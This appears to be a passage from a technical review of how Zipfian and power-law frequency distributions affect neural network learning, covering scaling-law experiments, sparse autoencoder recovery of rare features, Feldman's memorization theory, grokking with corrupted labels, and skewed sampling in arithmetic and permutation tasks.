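In the first task, a network had to identify the top symbol from the whole sequence. With equal frequencies, the error stayed high until the training set passed a certain size, then fell in a single S-shaped drop. With power-law frequencies, the error first stayed on a plateau whose length depended on the hierarchy. It then fell as 1/D^((α−1)/α), the same rate as in the parity task, so skew did determine how quickly more data helped in this case.

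When networks instead predicted the last symbol from the earlier ones, which is closer to what language models do, the hierarchy alone determined the exponent. With more data, a network can detect weaker correlations between more distant symbols and so reconstruct another level of the grammar. In the main experiment, each level had 32 symbols, and each symbol expanded into a pair by one of eight rules. According to the theory, each further level takes about 64 times as much data and cuts the remaining loss to a quarter. Since 4 is the cube root of 64, the remaining loss falls as 1/D^(1/3), where D is the amount of data. The loss of transformers trained on these data fell at that rate whether the rules were equally common, skewed, or so skewed that one rule had all the probability.

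A power-law scaling curve isn't by itself evidence of power-law frequencies. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, skew in the rule frequencies affects the level at which the loss finally settles and the details of the curve, but not its overall slope. Rare rules still take longer to learn, because the data needed for a rule is inversely proportional to its frequency, and they find that a network can't infer a rare rule from the common ones.

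The tail in this experiment was also short. With eight rules and α = 2, the most common rule appears 64 times as often as the rarest, so learning the rarest rule takes about as much extra data as adding one more level to the grammar. A language has millions of names and facts, many of them far rarer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about grammar than about isolated facts.

Wang and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on arithmetic modulo 23. Their expressions combined addition, subtraction and multiplication and had lengths from 1 to 10. One training set contained equal numbers of each length, and in the other the share of length L was proportional to 1/L². The model and training procedure were the same for both.

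Networks learned short expressions first and long ones last, whether the mixture of lengths was skewed or uniform. Wang and colleagues compared the order in which the two networks learned 5,955 test expressions and found a correlation of 0.87. Stepwise learning in a fixed order therefore doesn't require a skewed mixture. The mixture did affect the average loss, which fell almost in a straight line for much of training and showed no clear power law when all lengths were equally common.

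This experiment varied how often the network saw each level of difficulty, but it didn't make some numbers rarer than others. The equal mixture wasn't uniform over expressions, because there are far more long expressions than short ones, so each long one appeared much less often. The comparison shows that differences in difficulty can produce the steps, but it doesn't rule out that the frequency of individual items also plays a role.

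Wang and colleagues also showed that frequency directly affects learning. They stopped the arithmetic training partway and resumed it after moving 10 percentage points of the sampling from examples the network already knew to examples it was about to learn. The network learned those sooner, reaching a target loss 2.3 times as fast in one run and 3.4 times as fast in another. Showing it more of the examples it would normally learn much later had little effect over the same period. Making an example more common seems to help mainly when the network is nearly ready to learn it, perhaps because the network first has to learn the simpler operations involved.

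### Why a sparse autoencoder gains little from a rare feature

A researcher can use a sparse autoencoder to look for a rare feature that a network has learned. The autoencoder has a limited number of dictionary items, and training adjusts them to reduce the average squared error of the reconstruction while keeping few items active at once. If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens and contributes a vector of squared length s, an item devoted to it can lower the average error by at most about ps.

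For a feature active on one token in a million, the average error falls by s/1,000,000. The autoencoder could instead use the item to better reconstruct a feature active on 1% of tokens, for instance by giving two variants of that feature separate items. If this removes 1% of the feature's squared length, the average error falls by s/10,000, a hundred times as much. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise note that very rare features are hard for an autoencoder to learn and that very common ones dominate the reconstruction error.

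The autoencoder's training data also contains few examples of rare features. In 500 million training tokens, a feature active once per million tokens appears about 500 times, and one active once per billion is more likely than not to be absent. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an example from Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, whose large autoencoder had items for some neighborhoods of San Francisco but none for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections. Templeton and colleagues suggested that capturing a concept found once per billion tokens might take a dictionary of about a billion items.

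### Tests of recovery against frequency

With synthetic data, researchers know every feature in advance, so they can check directly which ones an autoencoder recovers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of four autoencoder designs on data with heavy-tailed frequencies. All four explained 71% of the variance, but TopK, which keeps a fixed number of units active on each input, recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

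In a simpler version of the test, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the more realistic frequencies probably caused much of its drop in recovery. But rarity is not the only reason autoencoders miss features, because the other three designs failed in the simpler version too. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered just 3 of 3,200 features.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured how an autoencoder divides its items when it has fewer items than there are features. They trained TopK autoencoders with 80 items on 800 features, split into ten groups of 80 with Zipfian group frequencies. The number of items each group got was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4, so common groups got a larger share of the items than their share of the data. If the Zipf exponent is 1, the most common group supplies 34% of the data and gets about 38 of the 80 items,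 while the rarest supplies 3.4% and gets one or two.

No list of true features exists for a real language model, so Song and colleagues tested whether separate training runs find the same items. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 items on 500 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, changing only the random start. They paired the items of different runs and measured the cosine similarity of each pair's directions, which is 1 when they are identical.

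| Activations per million tokens | Number of items | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

The rarest items were much less reproducible than the most common ones. Paired items with low similarity also tended to differ in meaning. A language model rated from 1 to 10 how well the explanations of each pair matched. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7.

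These figures probably understate the problem, because features without an item in the autoencoder don't count toward the average similarity. Each band in the table spans about a 22-fold range of frequencies, so under Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, each should contain about 22 times as many features as the next more common band. But the rarest band has the second-fewest items, and an autoencoder with 16,384 items couldn't represent that many rare features. Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than recovery, because two runs can make the same mistake.

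Researchers can also compare dictionary items with concepts that people have labeled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this with photographs of birds and 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast color. For purple underparts, a rare attribute, the four photographs that most strongly activated the matching items showed no birds with purple underparts. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples, but it is a single case, and they didn't measure how matching varied with an attribute's frequency. Other failures had different causes. For instance, the items matched to orange upperparts also responded to orange underparts.

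Simple classifiers trained directly on the image model's activations identified the attributes much better than the matched items did, so the autoencoders missed information in the model. Without a comparison like this, or known features as in the synthetic tests, a researcher can't tell whether an item is missing because the autoencoder failed to find the feature or because the model never learned it.

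One result suggests that interpretability tools don't always handle rare features worse than common ones. Autoencoders often suffer from absorption, in which an item for a general property stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific item covers them. *C²R* (2026) presents a training penalty meant to reduce absorption and tests it on items that detect a word's first letter in Gemma-2-2B. With the penalty, the items for rare letters such as Q, J and X suffered no more absorption than those for common letters such as C and S. But even words that start with Q are common compared with most names and facts, so the test doesn't cover much rarer features.

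### Making rare features easier to find

One remedy is to make the rare features common in the autoencoder's training data. In 2024, Muhamed and colleagues used a sample of about 9,200 tokens of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general collection. They then took a general autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2b and trained it further on the retrieved text. It had items for a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than an autoencoder trained further on the general collection.

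They also tried changing the objective. Where ordinary training minimizes the average of the losses L_i on N examples, their "tilted" version minimizes

(1/t) log((1/N) Σ_i e^(tL_i))

When t is small, this is close to the average. When t is large, the examples with the highest losses dominate, so a rare example that the autoencoder reconstructs badly strongly affects training. Muhamed and colleagues report that training this way covered rare concepts more evenly but made the dictionary items less precise for controlling the model. Both methods are more efficient than training a billion-item dictionary, but retrieval works only if the researcher already knows which rare subject to look for.

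More recent work suggests that better training can recover some rare features without such a choice. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares methods on 16,384 synthetic features in 768 dimensions, divided into five groups by frequency. Changes designed to revive inactive items improved recovery even among the rare features, and the paper's own method, BeFOND, did better still in all five groups. So the fact that learning a rare feature does little to reduce the average error doesn't fully explain why standard autoencoders miss it.

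Klotz and colleagues edited photographs to change one attribute at a time and checked whether the matching dictionary items responded. The largest dictionaries often did worse on this test than medium-sized ones, even when their items matched the human labels better.

The choice of error measure also matters, because averaging over inputs gives rare features little weight. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) proposes measuring the error for each feature separately and averaging over features, so that each counts equally. On synthetic data with Zipfian frequencies, this measure was a good indicator of how consistently autoencoders learned the same features, but the usual squared error was not.

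### Why a few dense features don't test this

The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed relies on five frequencies, each active on nearly every input. If the five contributed equally, leaving one out would lose a fifth of the variance, so a reconstruction that explained 95% would have to include all five.

When feature frequencies have a heavy tail, a dictionary can get the same score while omitting many features. If 50,000 features of equal size have frequencies that follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, the most common 28,000 or so account for 95% of all activations. A dictionary could therefore leave out about 22,000 features and still cover that share.

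Every modular addition example provides data on all five frequencies, so a method's success in finding them doesn't show how it would perform on a feature that appears 500 times in 500 million tokens. A sparse autoencoder might even do badly on modular addition for an unrelated reason, because it favors features that are rarely active and the waves are almost always active.

Missing features are also easier to notice in modular addition, because a researcher can run all 12,769 input pairs and check whether the proposed features account for every answer. On natural text, leaving out a rare feature affects only the few inputs that contain it, and a test sample may not include any of them.

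## When is memorizing rare examples necessary?

A network has to memorize a fact to get it right when no rule gives the answer, as with the capital of Peru, even if the fact appeared only once in training. Modular addition does have a rule, and networks trained on it first memorize their training answers and later replace them with the rule. This can make memorization look like just an early stage that a good network leaves behind.

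### The cost of ignoring examples seen once

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorization by comparing what a learning algorithm A does with and without one example. Let S be the training set and let example i have input x_i and label y_i. Then

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i] − Pr[h′(x_i) = y_i]

where h is a model trained on S, h′ is a model trained on S without example i, and the probabilities cover the randomness of training. If models get an example right 95% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time otherwise, its memorization score is 0.85.

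In Feldman's basic setting there is a fixed collection of items, each with a label and a frequency. The learner sees n random draws with their labels and then faces new draws from the same collection, so a training item can come up again in the test. The learner knows how frequencies are distributed in general but not which items are common. For any algorithm,

error ≥ opt + Σ_ℓ τ_ℓ E[u_ℓ]

The term opt is the lowest expected test error that any algorithm can reach. It is above zero because some test items never appeared in training. The term u_ℓ is the number of different items that appeared exactly ℓ times in training and that the trained model still gets wrong, and E[u_ℓ] is its average. The cost of each such item is

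τ_ℓ = E[α^(ℓ+1) (1−α)^(n−ℓ)] / E[α^ℓ (1−α)^(n−ℓ)]

where α is the frequency of an item and E averages over the items. The factor α^ℓ(1−α)^(n−ℓ) is proportional to the chance that an item of frequency α appears exactly ℓ times in n draws. The numerator has one more factor of α, so the fraction is an average of α that gives most weight to the frequencies that best explain ℓ appearances. In other words, τ_ℓ is the expected frequency of an item that appeared ℓ times, and a model that gets the item wrong adds that much to its test error.

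For 50,000 draws from 50,000 items that follow Zipf's law, Feldman calculates that τ_1 is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the draws are singletons, items that appear only once. A model that gets all of them wrong adds 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, to its error. A model that guesses among ten equally likely labels gets a tenth of them right, so it adds about 7 points, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%.

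A learner can't tell which singletons are worth memorizing. In one of Feldman's examples, half of the probability belongs to n/2 items with frequency 1/n and the other half to n²/2 items with frequency 1/n². With n = 10,000, a training set contains about 1,840 singletons from the first group and 5,000 from the second. Those from the first group account for about 18% of future draws, and those from the second for only 0.005%. A learner that skips the useless singletons will also skip the useful ones, because both look the same after one appearance.

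Rarity alone therefore doesn't make memorization worthwhile. Feldman also proves that ignoring singletons adds negligible error if no items have frequencies near 1/n, even when singletons make up much of the training set. A heavy tail matters because it has items at every level of rarity, so some have frequencies near 1/n for a wide range of dataset sizes n.

Photographs and sentences rarely repeat exactly, so Feldman extends the theorem to subgroups of similar examples, such as one bird species seen from one angle. The extension assumes that fitting one member of a subgroup changes the model's predictions for the others. If this effect is weak, not fitting rare examples adds less error. Fitting singletons is the best policy as long as the given label is more likely to be correct than any other, even though this can mean memorizing a mislabeled example. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning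 via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes later work that used information theory to reach a similar conclusion about singletons.

### Tests on images and text

Measuring memorization directly would require retraining a network many times without each example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of networks on random 70% samples of each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). For every example, they compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it.

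About 32% of the ImageNet examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing an equally large random set lowered it by 2.6 points. The difference is modest, but the memorized examples included mislabeled images and outliers as well as unusual examples of their class.

A more specific prediction is that memorizing a single example should help with particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 35 pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. Of the 1,462 ImageNet test images involved, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image.

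Removing the influential training images from CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images paired with them, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. This is good evidence that memorizing rare examples can help, though some of the benefit comes from how people collected the data. The strongest influences almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but more than 80% of the pairs had weaker influences and mostly showed similar images that weren't from the same series.

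Feldman and Zhang also tested where the memorization happens. They kept the features of a fully trained network and retrained only its last layer on the random samples. Then 38 CIFAR-100 examples had a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. So most of the memorization was in the earlier layers, where interpretability researchers look for general features.

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, found similar results in three language tasks by estimating each example's influence without retraining. On a set of film-review sentences, removing the 30% with the highest memorization scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The memorized sentences had unusual content, as 36% of the phrases in the most memorized tenth of negative reviews were positive, compared with 23% in negative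 reviews overall.

Language models trained from scratch also memorize rare material. According to *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), the training documents with the rarest words were typically the most memorized, even though the researchers had removed duplicates. One was a sequence of Japanese words that the model could reproduce in full from a single token.

### Modular addition with arbitrary answers

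Memorization is unnecessary in modular addition because the answers follow a rule. Replacing the correct answers with random ones would remove that rule, but the 12,769 pairs of numbers would stay equally common. A network that memorized the 30% of pairs it trained on and guessed on the rest would then get about 30.6% of all pairs right, compared with 0.9% if it memorized nothing. Each forgotten training pair would lower total accuracy by 1/12,769, or 0.30/n for a training set of n ≈ 3,830, which is not far below the 0.47/n in the Zipf example.

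Equal frequencies therefore don't remove the need to memorize. The usual test for grokking couldn't detect the benefit of memorizing, because it uses only pairs left out of training. Accuracy on those pairs would be 0.9% whether or not the model memorized the training pairs.

With the correct answers restored, a network can work out the rule from the other training pairs. Feldman shows that fitting an example requires memorizing it only to the extent that the network couldn't predict its label from the rest of the training set. The average memorization score equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy, so in a modular addition network it is close to 1 before grokking and close to 0 afterwards. The average can fall this far because all the pairs follow the same rule, and it would also be close to 0 for a learner that had found the rule from pairs that were not equally common.

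Frequency affects how much there is to memorize after a given number of draws. Suppose a learner makes 500,000 draws from 50,000 items with arbitrary labels. About 23 items will appear exactly once if all are equally common, compared with about 11,900 if their frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1.

A similar contrast between rules and arbitrary facts appears in research on why language models make up false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a model whose probabilities match the data must invent certain arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. That share matters because it estimates the total probability of facts the model has never seen. The paper adds that errors on systematic facts like arithmetic have no such statistical cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a related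 lower bound on errors that depends on how many prompts appear only once.

### Storing data points instead of features

Feldman's theorem does not depend on how the learner works internally. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied how a network arranges memorized examples internally. They used the toy model of superposition with 10,000 features and two dimensions. Each feature was active on 0.1% of inputs, so an input had ten active features on average. They rescaled every input to length 1. Earlier experiments with this model used unlimited fresh data, but here each network trained on a fixed set of T examples.

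With small training sets, the feature directions looked disordered, but the training examples formed a neat polygon with one corner for each example. The network had stored whole data points in superposition. Data points appear one at a time, like the entries of a lookup table, and two random inputs share only 0.01 active features on average, so they hardly interfere with each other.

With large training sets, the network stored five of the real features as a pentagon and mostly ignored the other 9,995. Between these two regimes, the network formed neither arrangement cleanly, and the average test loss rose before falling again, a pattern called double descent. Double descent often occurs when training labels contain errors, but these data had none. Henighan and colleagues attribute it to the unavoidable errors from squeezing 10,000 features into two dimensions. They caution that the result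 may not carry over to real models.

Two outside researchers replicated the main pattern. One of them, Adam Jermyn, found that networks began to learn features at about 20,000 examples, whereas in the original experiments the change came at about 5,000. Neither side could explain the difference.

### How many repeats does it take?

Jermyn also tested two explanations for the switch to features. The first was that weight decay limits how many data points a network can store. If so, stronger weight decay should make the switch happen earlier, but it had no visible effect. The second, which fits the results much better, was that a network needs to see each feature several times in different combinations to separate it from the features around it. Across very different levels of sparsity, networks with two dimensions learned features once each feature had appeared about 10 times in the training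 set.

The figure of 10 is approximate. At an activation probability of 0.1%, the two estimates of the switching point correspond to 5 and 20 appearances. The pattern was also less clear in wider networks. All features in these experiments were equally frequent, so they reached the threshold together, which wouldn't happen with Zipfian frequencies.

A data point can also repeat. Jermyn estimated when a network should store a repeated data point instead of a feature by comparing how much each reduces the loss. Let T be the number of training examples, N the number of features, q the activation probability and A the typical size of an active feature. A feature appears about Tq times, so learning it reduces the loss by roughly ATq. A data point has about Nq active features, so storing one that appears R times reduces the loss by roughly RANq. The two are equal when R = T/N, regardless of q.

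In the trained networks, the boundary was close to R = 0.4 T/N when T/N was large. With 10,000 features, this means 4 repeats for 100,000 examples and 40 for a million. When T/N was small, networks needed more repeats than this formula predicts. In a network trained on 30,000 examples, a data point that appeared five times replaced one of the five features the network would otherwise have stored. With more than five repeated data points, the network stored five of them and no features.

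These networks don't store examples that appear once in a large training set, which is consistent with Feldman's theorem. Each example in the toy model is a random combination of features that will almost never recur, so storing it wouldn't help on new data. The toy network also has only two dimensions, whereas the theorem puts no limit on storage. A real model may have to give up some useful examples that appear only once to make room for something more common.

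Some evidence from language models suggests that the effect of repeats depends on their number relative to the size of the training set. *Hubble* (2025) compares models with 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with the same extra passages inserted into both datasets. The models trained on the larger dataset memorized the passages less well. Competition for space, as in the toy model, is one possible reason. But the repeats were also further apart in the larger dataset, and models were worse at remembering passages that appeared early in training, which suggests that forgetting plays a part.

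### Can a network memorize rare items as easily as common ones?

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, studied memorization of data with no underlying rule. They generated 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits and sampled them according to Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. They trained a transformer to predict each bit from the ones before it, and counted a sequence as memorized when the average accuracy on its bits reached 90%.

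The networks memorized sequences roughly in order of frequency. The number they could store grew in proportion to their parameter count, at about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Loss and accuracy depended on network size in the same way when all sequences were equally common.

Rarer sequences needed fewer presentations to be learned. The number fell with a sequence's rank k as 1/k^0.7 in 12-layer networks and as 1/k^0.85 in one-layer networks. In a 12-layer network, a sequence that appeared a tenth as often as another therefore needed about a fifth as many presentations, so it took about twice as long to learn.

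This is probably because networks get better at memorizing with practice and reach the rare sequences late in training. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by replacing all the sequences with new ones partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance but then rose much faster than it had at the start. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation.

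The networks forgot the old sequences during retraining. When the researchers put the old feedforward layers (the layers of neurons that follow attention) back into the retrained network, accuracy on the old sequences rose above chance again. This suggests that the feedforward layers store the sequences, while the attention layers learn a general way of representing sequences that also works for new ones.

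These results complicate theories in which every item needs the same number of examples, such as Michaud and colleagues' scaling law. If rarer items need fewer examples, a network learns them sooner than these theories predict. But even the rarest of the 100,000 sequences appeared about 42 times in the longer training runs, so most of the experiment provides little evidence about facts that occur only once or twice. The sequences also all had the same form, so training on some of them prepares a network unusually well for the rest.

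*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026) looks for the smallest network that can memorize a complete set of made-up facts. When all the facts were equally common, the minimum width grew only logarithmically with their number, and a one-layer network of width 19 could memorize 49,920 facts. Width alone understates the network's size, because each new entity also had its own vector in the vocabulary table. At the largest size, this table held 99% of all parameters, and the network as a whole stored about 2 bits of information per parameter.

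In tests with up to 12,480 facts, facts with Zipfian frequencies needed a similar width to equally frequent ones. So unequal frequencies don't by themselves make a set of facts harder to store. But every training batch contained every fact, with the rarest appearing once and the most common up to 12,480 times. Training could last for 40,000 batches, so the network saw even its rarest fact thousands of times. The tests therefore reproduced the unequal frequencies of natural data, but didn't include facts that appear only a few times in training.

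The networks needed less width when some facts followed from others, as "b is a sibling of a" follows from "a is a sibling of b". Modular addition is the extreme case, where one rule gives every answer. The reduction appeared only after the researchers tuned weight decay and the learning-rate schedule as well as the learning rate and batch size.

### Using a memorized example in a new combination

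Feldman's theory explains why memorizing an example helps with similar test examples. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) showed that it can also help with examples unlike any in the training set. The paper's theory covers linear models, where the correct answer is the sum of the active features' contributions. If a rare feature appears once, alongside common features whose contributions the model has already learned, the model can work out the rare feature's contribution by subtraction. For example, if the common features contribute 5 and the answer is 8, the rare feature must contribute 3. The model can then add 3 when the rare feature appears in any other combination.

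The same thing can happen in neural networks. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to add the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits with Zipfian frequencies, but ten were characters from other alphabets, each assigned a value from 0 to 9 and used in only one training example. Each test input contained two of these ten characters, which no training example did. The table shows the test loss with and without strong weight decay.

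| How the network combines the three images | No weight decay | Weight decay of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each image separately and adds the scores | 0.176 | 2.87 |
| Processes each separately, then applies a linear layer | 0.166 | 1.55 |
| Processes each separately, then applies a two-layer network | 0.135 | 0.645 |
| Mixes the images from the first layer on | 23.0 | 23.7 |

Weight decay hardly affected the training loss, which stayed at about 0.05 or less, but it made the test loss 5 to 16 times as large in the first three networks. These networks had lost the characters that appeared only once in training. The fourth network failed even when it memorized its training data, so memorization helps with new combinations only if the network stores the parts separately. The test used the same ten character images as training, so it doesn't show that a network could recognize a new drawing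 of a character that appeared once.

### What grokking teaches about exceptions

Weight decay helps a modular addition network drop its memorized answers, but in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues it removed information that the network needed. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) combined these situations by training networks on modular addition with some wrong answers. The wrong answers are exceptions to the rule, so a network can only memorize them.

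In one experiment, a network trained on half of all pairs, and 35% of those pairs had random answers. Without weight decay or similar penalties, the network learned both the rule and the exceptions, with close to 100% accuracy on both the training and test pairs. With enough weight decay, test accuracy was still 100%, but training accuracy settled near 65%. The network first memorized the wrong answers, then replaced them with the correct sums. When the training set was very small or contained too many wrong answers, networks memorized everything and never learned the rule.

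The network that kept both the rule and the exceptions used different neurons for each. Removing the neurons whose weights were close to a single wave destroyed the rule but left the exceptions intact. Removing the neurons with irregular weights had the opposite effect.

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found the separation less clean in ReLU networks than Doshi and colleagues did in networks whose neurons square their inputs. When 80% of the training pairs had wrong answers, a ReLU network seemed from its outputs to have hardly learned the rule. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, test accuracy was almost perfect. The discarded parts of the weights contained most of the memorized errors. Sorting whole neurons into two groups worked less well, since many neurons contributed to both memorizing and generalizing.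 The networks also memorized the wrong answers slightly earlier than they fitted the correct ones, even where a rule was available for most of the data.

In these experiments, dropping an exception counts as a success because the tests use only correct sums. The training data alone doesn't show whether a network should drop an exception, since a wrong sum and the past tense of an irregular verb both appear to break a pattern. Dropping the irregular verb would cause a mistake every time the verb came up again. Whether a network should keep an exception depends on whether it is true and how often it will recur, and modular addition with random errors has no exceptions worth keeping.

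Where language follows rules, as in regular plurals, researchers could look for a shift like the one in grokking, from memorized answers to a rule. For isolated facts, no rule can replace the memorized answer, so weight decay can only weaken it. The rarest facts are the most vulnerable because storing them reduces the average loss the least.

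## What happens when only the input distribution of an arithmetic task is changed?

Modular addition differs from natural data in its rule, its features and its input frequencies, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. Several experiments change only how the training examples are sampled and keep the task and the network the same. In most of them, networks learned more from skewed inputs than from uniform ones, even when the test inputs were uniform.

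### Greatest common divisors

In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find the largest number that divides two integers, such as 40 for 160 and 120. The integers ranged from 1 to a million, which gives 10¹² possible pairs, far too many to train on them all. Charton encoded each integer as a string of digits in a chosen base. He tested the networks on uniformly random pairs and on a balanced set with about 1,000 pairs for each greatest common divisor from 1 to 100.

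Uniform inputs produce skewed answers in this task. The chance that two random integers have k as their greatest common divisor is about 6/(π²k²), so 61% of pairs have the answer 1 and only about 0.006% have the answer 100. A network can therefore do well on random pairs while predicting few of the divisors correctly. The best network trained on uniform pairs got 96.8% of random pairs right but only 38 of the 100 divisors.

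Charton then drew the two integers from a log-uniform distribution, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. The probability of a number n is then roughly proportional to 1/n, as in Zipf's law. In another version, Charton made the answers log-uniform too, so divisor k had a probability proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². The table shows how many of the 100 divisors the networks learned.

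| Training pairs | Base 10 | Base 420 | Base 2401 | Best of any base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform integers | 13 | 38 | 14 | 38 |
| Log-uniform integers | 48 | 59 | 73 | 73 |
| Log-uniform integers and answers | 65 | 88 | 89 | 91 |

Sampling the integers log-uniformly leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, so the rise from 38 to 73 comes from the inputs alone. But this sampling also makes the examples easier. Both integers are below 100 in 11% of the log-uniform pairs, compared with about one in 100 million uniform pairs, and Charton suggests that networks memorize these small cases and build on them. Changing the distribution of answers makes them less skewed than they would naturally be, and with uniform integers, that change alone raised the best result from 38 to 62. The best combination in the table uses both changes, so its inputs are more skewed and its answers are less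 skewed.

Making all answers equally frequent had a strange effect, which depends on how the networks solve the task. In base 10, the last digits of a number show whether it is divisible by divisors such as 2, 4 and 5, but not whether it is divisible by 3 or 7. A network that has learned only these tests can't distinguish a pair whose greatest common divisor is 6 from one where it is 14. It puts both in the class of pairs divisible by 2 and gives the whole class one answer. When the answers are skewed, the smallest correct answer in a class is also the most common, so the network answers 2. Charton could therefore predict nearly every output by taking the largest divisor the network had learned that divides both numbers.

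When all answers are equally common, no member of a class is a better guess than the others, and small changes in the weights determine which one the network gives. In four successive rounds of training, one base-10 network answered 1, 19, 73 and then 7 for the class that should get 1. Its accuracy on random pairs was 81%, 6% and 4% in the first three rounds. The number of correct divisors on the balanced test hardly changed, because the network still sorted the pairs into the same classes.

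In base 1000, the outputs became even harder to predict. After 400 rounds, the network gave 18 different answers to pairs in the default class. But by round 740 it could correctly predict 95 of the 100 divisors, more than any network trained on log-uniform answers. It did worst on the smallest divisors, with only 43% accuracy on pairs whose answer is 1. A skewed distribution of answers thus made these networks easier to explain mainly by making one guess in each class stand out.

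### Skew without easier examples

In *The Power of Power Law*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) separated skew from difficulty by choosing the common items at random. In their first experiment, a 0.6-billion-parameter transformer learned to evaluate expressions such as 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3 without writing intermediate steps. Each expression had four operations and used numbers from 1 to 50. In one training set, all 50 numbers were equally common. In the other, each number's frequency was proportional to 1/rank, with ranks assigned at random, so the most common number made up 22% of draws and the rarest 0.4%.

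Averaged over four runs, the network trained on skewed data reached about 82% accuracy on uniformly sampled test expressions, compared with about 64% for the one trained on uniform data. The network trained on skewed data did better even though 39 of the 50 numbers appeared less often in its training data than they did under uniform sampling.

The difference was larger for permutations, which are ways of rearranging items. Five items have 120 permutations, which together form the group S5. The network received four of them and had to output the single permutation that results from combining them. This task is exhaustive, with 207 million possible inputs. A four-layer transformer didn't learn it from uniform inputs, but learned it almost perfectly when the frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5.

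At that exponent, the most common permutation makes up about 41% of the draws, while the 24 rarest together make up about 0.9%. But 59% of uniform test inputs contain at least one of those 24. So the network must have learned the rare permutations as well as the common ones.

The networks learned the task only when the skew was steep enough. When Wang and colleagues tested different exponents, they ranked the permutations in their standard order, which makes the one that leaves everything in place the most common and speeds up learning a little. Networks failed with exponents of 0.5 and 0.75 but learned with 1, 1.25 and 1.5. With a random order, even an exponent of 1 was too low. Networks also learned more slowly when the permutations were divided into groups and only the groups differed in frequency.

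A network trained on uniform inputs still learned the task with a curriculum that began with single permutations and worked up to four, although its progress stalled several times. Combining the curriculum with skewed sampling shortened those delays. Skewed sampling also sped up learning on artificial school math problems and on questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Alice?"

### Why equal frequencies give a weak first gradient

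Wang and colleagues explain the advantage with a simpler task. There are d skills, each with a hidden sign, +1 or −1. An input is a list of k skills, and the answer is the product of their signs. For example, if the signs are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the answer is +1. The learner sees only the lists and their answers, and has to work out the sign of each skill.

The learner in their analysis stores a number w_j for each skill and predicts the product of the stored numbers. Training reduces the squared error by small steps. On average, one step changes w_j by

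ηkp_j (A^(k−1) w*_j − B^(k−1) w_j)

Here η is the step size, p_j is the frequency of skill j, w*_j is its true sign, A = Σ_i p_i w_i w*_i, and B = Σ_i p_i w_i². The first term pushes w_j toward the true sign, and the second pulls it toward zero.

A measures how well the stored numbers agree with the true signs, with common skills counting for more. The stored numbers start out random, so if all d skills are equally common, the agreements and disagreements mostly cancel, and A is only about r/√d, where r is the typical size of the starting numbers. Under a steep power law, a few common skills dominate the sum, so much less cancels and A is larger. Raising A to the power k − 1 then turns this moderate difference into a very large one.

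The table compares the two cases for 100 skills and four skills per input, leaving out the factors of r.

| | Equal frequencies | Power law, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of A | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| A³ | 0.001 | 0.094 |
| First push on the most common skill (p_j A³) | 0.00001 | 0.039 |
| First push on the rarest skill (p_j A³) | 0.00001 | 0.00004 |

Under the power law, the most common skill gets a push nearly 4,000 times as strong as it would with equal frequencies. More surprisingly, the rarest skill also gets a push about four times as strong, although it appears only about a twenty-fourth as often.

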